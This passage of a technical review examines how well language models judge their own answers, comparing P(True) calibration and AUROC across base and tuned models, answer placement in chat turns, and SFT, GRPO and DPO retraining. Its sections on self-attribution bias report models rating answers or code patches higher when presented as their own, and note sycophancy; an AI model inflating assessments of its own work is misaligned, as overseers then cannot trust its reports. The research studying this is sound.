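| HotpotQA with the source text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Natural Questions with the source text | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Maths problems | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Film roles | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
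| Film review sentiment | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Sentence entailment | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pronouns (Winogrande) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Tuning did not worsen P(True)'s ranking of answers overall. It improved the ranking on eight of the ten tasks for Llama-3-8B, while Mistral-7B improved on five and got worse on four. Scores were low throughout, and even the best mean, 0.60, is much closer to guessing than to what a useful filter would need.

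The two versions of a model judged different answers, which complicates the comparison. On the maths problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 89% with tuning, so the tuned model's errors came from a much smaller and presumably harder set of questions. TriviaQA is a fairer test because accuracy changed little. Mistral-7B got 63% right before and after tuning, and Llama-3-8B went from 66% to 69%, yet AUROC rose by 0.11 for both. Orgad and colleagues also excluded questions that a model refused to answer. If the tuned models refused more often when they were likely to be wrong, this exclusion would have removed some of their most easily detected errors and probably lowered their AUROC.

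Tuning seems to have hardly changed how much information the models held about their errors, but on trivia their answers to the True/False question reflected more of it. Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. On TriviaQA, the classifiers' AUROC was almost the same before and after tuning, at 0.84 and 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B. On maths it fell slightly for both models. Tuned models have been trained to answer questions in a requested format, so a base model with twenty solved examples in its prompt might close the gap or reverse it.

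Most of the tuned Llama-3-8B's advantage also disappeared when the prompt contained only the exact answer instead of the full reply. The mean AUROC was then 0.59 for the base version and 0.61 for the tuned one. For Mistral-7B the means were 0.57 and 0.59.

Winobias is the one clear case of harm. The task is to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences that may contradict a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. The tuned Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.45 with its full reply and 0.40 with only the answer, so it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. A stereotype that produces a wrong answer may also make that answer look correct when the model evaluates it.

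### Choosing among several of one's own answers

These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so a model can do well by recognising which questions are easy. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having models choose between answers to the same question. Each model generated several answers at temperature 0.7, then read them all, along with a few solved examples, and replied with the number of the one it judged best. The paper measured generation by the accuracy of an answer picked at random, and discrimination by the accuracy of the model's choice.

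If a model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, choosing among them is only as accurate as picking at random. The table gives the gain in accuracy from choosing, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | −16.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.2 | −5.9 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
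| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Tuning had no consistent effect. On GSM8K, all three Llama 2 models got worse at choosing after tuning, and the 70B version went from a small gain to a loss of almost six points. Llama 3 8B got better on both tasks. The TriviaQA results for Llama 3 70B may contain a copying error, since the paper lists the same pair of accuracies, 64.2% and 65.3%, for both the base and tuned versions.

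Some of the losses may come from Jiang and colleagues giving a model the score of its worst candidate whenever it didn't respond with a valid number. Usually fewer than 5% of replies were invalid, but even that rate could turn a small gain into a loss. The 17-point loss of the Llama 2 7B base model is too large to explain this way unless its rate of invalid replies was far above average. Choosing at random would have caused no loss, so the model must have either systematically preferred worse answers or often failed to follow the format.

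Small gains are also weaker evidence against discrimination than they look. Suppose there are two candidates per question and exactly one of them is right on a share $m$ of the questions. On all other questions the choice makes no difference. If the model picks the right candidate with probability $w$ when there is one to pick, its gain is

$$m\,(w - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Here $w$ is the AUROC restricted to pairs of answers to the same question. Low temperatures make the candidates more alike, so $m$ may be small. The 2.2-point gain of the Llama 2 70B base model on GSM8K would imply a $w$ of 0.61 if $m = 0.2$, and 0.72 if $m = 0.1$. The tuned Llama 3 70B solved 92.2% of the problems before choosing, so it had little room to improve.

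Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating between answers than at generating them. They report in the text that 54 of 56 comparisons were not significant, but the caption of the results table puts 54 below the 0.05 threshold. The text gives the correct count, since only two p-values in the table are below 0.05, both on TriviaQA (0.00 for the Llama 2 70B base model and 0.01 for GPT-3.5-turbo). A high p-value means only that the test found too little evidence that choosing between answers helps, not that it is useless.

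The TriviaQA p-values also don't fit the stated sample of 17,944 questions. Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares $b$, the questions that only the choice got right, with $c$, those that only the random pick got right. Its test statistic is approximately

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

For the Llama 2 13B base model, a gain of 1.4 points means that $b - c$ is about 251. Even if the two picks had disagreed on every question, $z$ would be about 1.9 and the one-sided p-value about 0.03, but the table lists 0.07. If they had disagreed on a fifth of the questions, $z$ would be above 4. Perhaps the test used only some of the questions. If it used all of them, several of the small gains on TriviaQA are real.

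Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong candidate answers with ones that were easier to rule out. On TriviaQA they used correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong number by 100. Every model they tested on GSM8K then became better at choosing among the candidates, and on TriviaQA choosing beat generating by a wide margin. The models could follow the instructions but had difficulty with their own plausible mistakes. A test like the MMLU test of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, where the model would never have picked most of the proposed answers, may therefore overstate how well the model judges its own answers.

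### Do more capable tuned models judge better?

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence by the probability of the letter the model chose, not by asking the True/False question. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their probabilities often ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and this ranking was better in more accurate models. Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% correctly and reached 0.86. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not significant.

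With only 14 models, an observed correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.67 and 0.36. Calibration error did not clearly fall as models improved, but the sample is too small to conclude that the two are unrelated.

Plaut and colleagues also showed that ranking answers by confidence can be useful even when the confidence is miscalibrated. They gave one point for a right answer, none for declining to answer and minus two for a wrong one. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a cut-off for each model, below which it would decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. A calibrated model would not have needed labelled questions to set the cut-off, because under this scoring it should answer whenever its confidence is above two-thirds.

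Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that the better chat models still have a good deal of this information. But they tested no base models, so they can't say how much there was before fine-tuning.

For P(True) itself, the pattern seems similar but weaker. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) removed the answer options from MMLU, so models had to write their own answers, and had a stronger model grade them. They computed the normalised probability of "True" for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but ECE did not improve. In the same models, the average token probability of the written answer predicted correctness poorly, although the probability of the chosen letter had worked well on the multiple-choice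 version. Plaut and colleagues' results may therefore depend on questions that a single letter can answer.

### P(True) against confidence stated in words

If tuning distorts a model's probabilities, one alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. Tuned models follow such requests well, and the method doesn't require access to probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued for this method in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using results from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science questions of SciQ, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often halving ECE.

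The evidence on P(True) is narrower. Tian and colleagues compared the two methods directly only for gpt-3.5-turbo, and they had to estimate the probability of "True" by sampling replies. Such an estimate is coarse near 0 and 1. If the real probability is 0.99, ten samples will all be "True" about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of 1.

Three years later, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU. They asked the models for confidence as a percentage and, separately, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They mapped the phrases to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table gives means over the same six models.

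| Version | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentage | ECE, phrase | Brier, P(True) | Brier, percentage | Brier, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Tuned | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Tuned with template | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

With the template, P(True) had a lower ECE and Brier score than confidence stated in words for every model except Gemma 3 4B, where stated confidence did better. No model's stated confidence beat the constant guess in that condition. Tuning also made stated confidence worse, so asking for confidence in words did not avoid the problem.

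The contradiction may come mostly from differences in test design. Tian and colleagues measured confidence in a model's own answers. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of only 0.10 on its own answers. If the same model has to rate all four options, one of which is right, and still always states 90%, its ECE is 0.65. The MMLU test uses this four-option design, and its mean ECE of 0.61 for percentages is close to what a fixed 90% would produce.

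The two studies also obtained the stated confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the probabilities of all the possible percentages, corrected each for how likely the model was to write it without seeing the question, and took the highest. This should reduce the influence of the model's habit of writing certain percentages, but the result isn't the number a chatbot user would see. The ranking of the methods is unstable even within their study. When the proposed option was in the user's message, the phrases had a mean Brier score of 0.18, against 0.21 for P(True).

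## Why tuned models rate an answer higher when it is their own

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model has no explicit way of telling which words in its prompt are its own. A chat template marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, and tuning trains the model to write the assistant's messages. A researcher can then make the same answer look like the model's own or somebody else's by putting it in an assistant message or a user message.

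Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two prompts on the tuned versions of their six open models. In one, the user asks an MMLU question, the assistant's turn contains one of the four options, and the user then asks whether it is correct. In the other, the user's message gives the question and the option and asks whether the option is correct. The researchers measured P(True) with both prompts for each of the four options. The model would have chosen only one of them, so its "own" answer here means the answer in the assistant's turn.

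The same comparison was run on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU (without the list of options), with a single answer in each prompt. The table shows how much the average P(True) rose when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.109 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.366 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
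| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.363 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.162 | 0.018 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.199 | 0.063 |
| Mean | 0.158 | 0.195 | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| Mean rise in ECE | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.071 | 0.063 |

P(True) rose in all 24 cases, and all but the two smallest rises on GSM8K and open-ended MMLU (0.022 and 0.006) were statistically significant. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Gemma 3 4B had the largest rise on both versions of MMLU and the smallest on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 70B was affected less than the 8B version on three tasks but more than twice as much on GSM8K. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed a smaller effect on MMLU, with rises of 0.076 in P(True) and 0.077 in ECE.

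### Four options that add up to 198%

Since only one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% with the options in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with them in the user's turn, depending on whether the researchers used P(True), percentages or phrases. The lowest total in each range must come from P(True), because a difference of 0.158 per option adds up to 63 percentage points over four options, the gap between 198% and 135%.

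A total of 198% proves that some of the scores are too high, even if we don't know the right answer. A model could reach a total of 100% without judging well, for example by giving each of four answers a score of 25%.

Ownership can't explain the whole excess, because the total is also above 100% when the answers are in the user's turn. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found a similar excess on TriviaQA. They had the tuned Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions, one at a time. The total P(True) often exceeded 100%, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. Their explanation is that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever the prompt suggests. Asked about an unfamiliar person, it might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate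 prompt, 60% to 1990.

They correct for this by dividing the score of an answer $c_0$ by the total for that answer and its rivals $c$, if the total is above 1:

$$\frac{P(\text{True} \mid c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; P(\text{True} \mid c_0) + \sum_c P(\text{True} \mid c)\bigr)}.$$

In practice, the correction also gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change how answers to different questions rank. An answer that scores 0.9 drops to 0.36 if two rivals score 0.8 each, but one that scores 0.7 stays at 0.7 if its two rivals score 0.1 each. The correction can't change which answer to a given question ranks highest, because all answers to that question share the same total. It needs no labelled answers, but the model must also produce and judge the rivals.

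### What might cause the effect

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should make a model score an answer higher when it appears in the user's message, but models scored it lower in every comparison. Sycophancy therefore can't be the main cause, though it may partly mask a larger effect in the other direction. The test of sycophancy was also mild, since the user asks about the answer without claiming to believe it.

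Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer. This reasoning is sound when the model really did give the answer. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, an option it chose is right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for an option picked at random.

On MMLU, though, the prompt presents each of the four options in turn as the model's own choice, which is false for at least three of them. A model that took this claim as evidence that the option was correct would look overconfident because of the test's design. The single-answer tasks are fairer because, according to the paper, the model generated those answers itself. ECE still rose on all three of these tasks, by 0.06 to 0.14 on average, so the forced options can't be the whole explanation.

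Evidence that an answer is its own would add little if a model could directly access the probability it had assigned to that answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*) found no sign of such access in 21 open models. They asked models, for example, which of two sentences was better English, and compared the replies with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than would be expected from how well they predicted those of similar models. The tests covered grammar and word prediction rather than facts, but the results make it plausible that models use the assistant label as a substitute for probabilities they can't access directly.

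Apparent authorship does seem to matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. Its first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 and cut how often it switched answers from 32.5% to 13.1%. But when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, the switch rate was 33.2%, about the same as the 31.3% with the answer hidden.

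In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time and its real ones 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying. However, the main experiment compares a visible answer with a missing one, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same answer were moved to the user's turn.

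Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's changes its position as well as its apparent author. In the assistant's turn, the answer comes one message before the question about it, while in the user's version both are in the same message. In the prompts for percentages and phrases, the wording also changes from "your answer" to "the answer". Tsui (2025) had the same problem in *Self-Correction Bench*, which placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

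Tsui's experiments suggest a possible source of such a difference. Supervised fine-tuning datasets typically contain almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, many with such corrections, reduced the difference by 76%, and models trained extensively on reasoning showed little or none. But these models were continuing a reply, not judging whether it was correct. A model that ends its turn after an error might still give that error a low P(True).

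Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closest to separating the effect of authorship from that of prompt form. They had models rate the correctness of software patches from 0 to 10, placing each patch in either a new user message or an earlier assistant turn. Models generally rated their own patches higher in the assistant turn, but this effect often disappeared when another model had written the patch. This suggests that authorship also matters, since position alone should have raised both sets of ratings equally.

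In a related test of security ratings, Khullar and colleagues left the code in the user's message and only told the model who had written it. The average ratings typically differed by half a point or less. Together with Kumaran and colleagues' result, this suggests that telling a model who wrote an answer can cancel the effect but can't easily create it.

Recognising its own text can't fully explain why a model rates it higher, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same effect on multiple-choice options that the model hadn't written and mostly wouldn't have chosen. The assistant's label probably raises the score of any text that follows it, and text that the model wrote may get a further increase.

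### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would keep the wording of the True/False question fixed and vary who wrote the answer, which turn contains it and who the prompt says wrote it. To control for position, the user could propose the answer, the assistant could reply with something neutral such as "Noted", and the user could then ask the True/False question. The answer would then be at least as far from the question as when it appears in the assistant's turn. If the difference in P(True) disappeared, position would be the cause.

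If the difference remained, the researchers could fill the assistant's turn with another model's answers, matched for accuracy. A smaller effect on those answers would mean that the model responds to something in its own text. The researchers could also tell the model that someone else wrote the assistant's turn, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Having the user claim that the answer is right would measure sycophancy.

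Khullar and colleagues ran part of this test on multiple-choice questions. Each model rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. The chosen option's rating rose more than the others', though the effect was weaker and less consistent across models than in the code tests.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for P(True). On MMLU, this lowered mean ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, closing about half the gap to the base models' 0.096. All six tuned models also had a lower ECE this way than on plain text without a template. Whether the template harms calibration therefore depends largely on where the answer goes.

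The remedy lowers confidence more than it improves calibration. The total fell from 198% to 135%, which means the average score went from about 0.50 to 0.34, while only a quarter of the options are right. Average overconfidence thus fell by nearly two-thirds, but ECE fell by only a third because some scores were now too low. In Qwen3 4B, P(True) dropped by 0.164 on average, but ECE barely changed, from 0.214 to 0.212.

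Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results can't directly show whether the remedy improves ranking. The upper limit used earlier, the Brier score minus the squared ECE, gives some indirect evidence. A dash again marks limits of 0.1875 or more.

| Model | Brier, assistant's turn | Brier, user's turn | Limit, assistant's turn | Limit, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
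| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.215 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.652 | 0.399 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.317 | 0.191 | – | 0.154 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit barely changes, so there is no sign of better ranking. Llama 3.1 70B is the most promising case. Its Brier score fell by 0.067, and if the remedy had left its ranking unchanged, the whole fall would have to come from better calibration. Since its average calibration error in the assistant's turn was only 0.113, that error would have to be very concentrated, for instance 0.6 on about a fifth of the options and zero on the rest. This is possible but unlikely, so the ranking probably improved as well.

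Gemma 3 4B's results are harder to interpret. Because its scores are probably nearly all close to 0 or 1, its average P(True) is roughly the share of options it accepts, and its Brier score is roughly the share of its verdicts that are wrong. The changes in both imply that the remedy made it reject about 38% more of the wrong options, but also about 12% more of the right ones. A stricter cut-off on the original scores might have done the same. Even with the remedy, 40% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 25% for a model that always answers "False". Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B did better than that baseline with their raw scores.

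Khullar and colleagues' code test provides better evidence on ranking, although it used ratings from 0 to 10 instead of P(True). When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new user message, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, mainly because its incorrect patches got higher ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch in the assistant's turn. A developer who tests a self-evaluation prompt on another model's answers could therefore miss the problem.

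## How tuned models' self-judgement varies from task to task

Xie and colleagues asked five released, tuned models whether their own answers were correct on GSM8K, on TriviaQA, and on TriviaQA with up to five retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives the results for the normalised Yes/No score, with each model's error rate in brackets. The error rate is also the ECE the model would have if it scored every answer 1.

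| Model | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, with documents | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.069 (0.075) | 0.255 (0.458) | 0.158 (0.273) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.787 | 0.859 | 0.835 | 0.026 (0.036) | 0.181 (0.270) | 0.124 (0.169) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.121 (0.140) | 0.411 (0.466) | 0.244 (0.295) |
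| Gemma-3-12B | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.045 (0.071) | 0.231 (0.280) | 0.148 (0.196) |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.137 (0.346) | 0.315 (0.395) | 0.164 (0.246) |

All five models had a higher AUROC on both versions of TriviaQA than on GSM8K, but each had its lowest ECE on GSM8K, so the two measures rank these tasks in opposite orders.

High accuracy explains most of those low ECEs. Qwen3-4B solves 92.5% of the GSM8K problems, so complete confidence in every answer would give it an ECE of only 0.075, and its actual ECE of 0.069 is barely better. When Xie and colleagues sorted its answers into ten equal groups by score, the average score was 1.000 in nine of them, although accuracy in those nine ranged from 84% to 99%. Its ECE on TriviaQA is nearly four times as high, but it is 44% below the error rate there, compared with 8% below on GSM8K. The retrieved documents lowered ECE mostly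 by improving the answers. Qwen3-4B's ECE is a little under 60% of its error rate with or without them. The exception on GSM8K is GLM-4-9B, which gets a third of the problems wrong but has an ECE of 0.137, so it must have given many of its answers lower scores.

### Retraining one model in three ways

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each. Each table cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

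| Further training | Average of all seven tasks | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 / 0.163 | 0.773 / 0.069 | 0.829 / 0.255 | 0.863 / 0.158 |
| SFT | 0.879 / 0.034 | 0.897 / 0.030 | 0.908 / 0.050 | 0.924 / 0.066 |
| GRPO | 0.809 / 0.135 | 0.799 / 0.052 | 0.869 / 0.191 | 0.886 / 0.150 |
| DPO | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.629 / 0.047 | 0.851 / 0.172 | 0.850 / 0.123 |

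SFT did best by a wide margin, but its training data included the same self-judgement task used in the test. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues trained the model on a mix of its own correct and incorrect answers, each paired with the right verdict. Ordinary assistant data probably contain few such examples, so this doesn't show that SFT in general calibrates P(True). It does support the earlier argument about the pretraining loss, because the same loss produced well-calibrated scores once the training data included verdicts on the model's own mistakes.

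According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but on average only DPO's AUROC worsened. GRPO barely changed average AUROC and lowered ECE. Its effect on AUROC depended on the type of task, with the mean falling from 0.795 to 0.778 on the four labelling tasks and rising from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three self-evaluation tasks.

Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO as the last stage of its original training, so the experiment compares more RL with SFT after RL. It does not test what RL does to a model that has had none. The new training also covered all seven test tasks, so no task was held out, though the test questions were new.

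This table shows the TriviaQA scores for each method. Xie and colleagues divided the answers into ten groups, from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest, and each cell gives a group's accuracy, then its average score.

| Tenth of answers | No further training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (lowest scores) | 17% / 0.00 | 5% / 0.12 | 14% / 0.00 |
| 4th | 34% / 0.98 | 23% / 0.31 | 30% / 0.00 |
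| 5th | 45% / 1.00 | 44% / 0.46 | 44% / 0.01 |
| 6th | 59% / 1.00 | 64% / 0.64 | 67% / 0.96 |
| 7th | 74% / 1.00 | 81% / 0.78 | 79% / 1.00 |
| 10th | 94% / 1.00 | 98% / 0.94 | 96% / 1.00 |

After GRPO, the score jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 where accuracy passes one half. Training gave one point for a correct verdict, which, as shown earlier, favours full confidence in whichever verdict is more likely. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of only 0.001. By the formula derived earlier, training would eventually add 100 to the log-odds of the score for an answer with a 55% chance of being right.

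The original model had the same kind of jump in the wrong place, giving scores near 1 to answers that were right only a third of the time. Moving the jump lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.255 to 0.191, while accuracy rose by just 0.2 percentage points. Xie and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower ECE to better accuracy, but that can't explain the drop here.

The one clear case of damage is DPO on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 even as ECE improved. With about 80 wrong answers among the 1,319 test problems, chance alone would typically move the AUROC by about 0.03. Outside the lowest-scoring tenth of answers, accuracy stayed between 93% and 98%, so the score had become nearly useless for finding the remaining errors.

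Xie and colleagues also used the scores to decide when Qwen3-4B should look up documents for a TriviaQA question. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from only 25% to 31%, because few scores fell between those values. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy. The benefit of SFT came mostly from being able to choose the lookup rate, since when both models looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, their gains were similar, at 8.3 points for the SFT model and 7.9 for the original.

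### Science questions and common misconceptions

Phalod ran the same self-check on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each model first chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token, then judged that option True or False. The table compares the AUROC of P(True) with that of a confidence score derived from those averages.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC, likelihood | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA, likelihood | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
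|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (base) | 53% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 47% | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 49% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 44% | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 53% | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 28% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 27% | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 40% | 0.614 | 0.494 |

Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether its answers were True or False raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA. A user who tolerates a 10% error rate could keep 46% of the model's answers on ARC-Challenge, but 0.3% on TruthfulQA.

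Two models scored below 0.5 on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek's 0.494 is indistinguishable from guessing, and it rose to 0.524 when Phalod reworded the question. TinyLlama's 0.363 is a real reversal, since its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones under both wordings.

The ARC-Challenge result slightly overstates how well the model judges its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was wrong on 40% of the questions when options were picked by average log-probability, and it would probably have avoided some of those errors by answering directly. Errors that come from the selection rule should be easy for the model to reject. Phalod also tried summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. On the answers picked by this rule, the summed score had an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is higher than P(True)'s, and the score doesn't require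 asking the model a second question.

Even when P(True) ranked answers well, it could be poorly calibrated. On ARC-Challenge, the 7B model's P(True) had a Brier score of 0.238, about the same as always guessing the model's average accuracy (0.240). On TruthfulQA, its Brier score was 0.363, much worse than the constant guess's 0.249.

This table does not isolate the effect of tuning. Phi-2, the only base model, matched the tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Challenge and beat it on TruthfulQA, but the two also differ in developer, size and pretraining data. The tuned models also differ widely among themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, but its AUROC on ARC-Challenge is 0.42 lower. It was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model and here has to judge answers in one token without reasoning, which may or may not explain the gap. Isolating the effect of tuning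 would require having the base version of each model judge the same answers.

### Why a model misses its own misconceptions

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly, so the wrong answers appear often in pretraining text. A model that has learned one of these errors will tend to give it as an answer and then judge it true, because the same weights produce both the answer and the judgement. A reasoning error may be easier for the model to detect, because it can conflict with other things the model has learned.

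Because AUROC is an average over pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the effect is easy to state. If a share $m$ of the wrong answers are misconceptions and the rest are slips, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m)\,A_{\text{slip}} + m\,A_{\text{misc}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC against that kind of error alone. Suppose slips are as easy to catch as the 7B model's errors on ARC-Challenge ($A_{\text{slip}} = 0.886$) and misconceptions look exactly as true as right answers ($A_{\text{misc}} = 0.5$). An AUROC of 0.667 would then mean that 57% of the errors are misconceptions. If a popular falsehood looks truer than an unfamiliar fact, $A_{\text{misc}}$ is below 0.5, and enough such errors can pull the total below 0.5 as well. Phalod is careful to call this kind of explanation an interpretation, since the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

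*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by separating errors that a model repeats from errors that vary. An error counted as repeated if 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. The paper then tested how well four tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, could distinguish each kind of error from right answers on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. P(True) had a lower AUROC on repeated errors in all eight comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.15. For Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ, it fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Semantic entropy, which treats repeated answers as more reliable, did much worse still, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors.

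Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, varying errors fell sharply with size, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly, so $m$ in the formula above goes up. A larger model's AUROC could therefore stall or fall even if the model became better at catching both kinds of error.

A different model may not share a misconception that a model fails to catch on a second pass. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B may simply make fewer errors because it is much larger, but Tan and colleagues found that a small second model also helps detect errors. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations detected repeated SciQ errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a classifier trained on Llama3.2-3B's activations when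 given the same answers raised the AUROC to 0.845.

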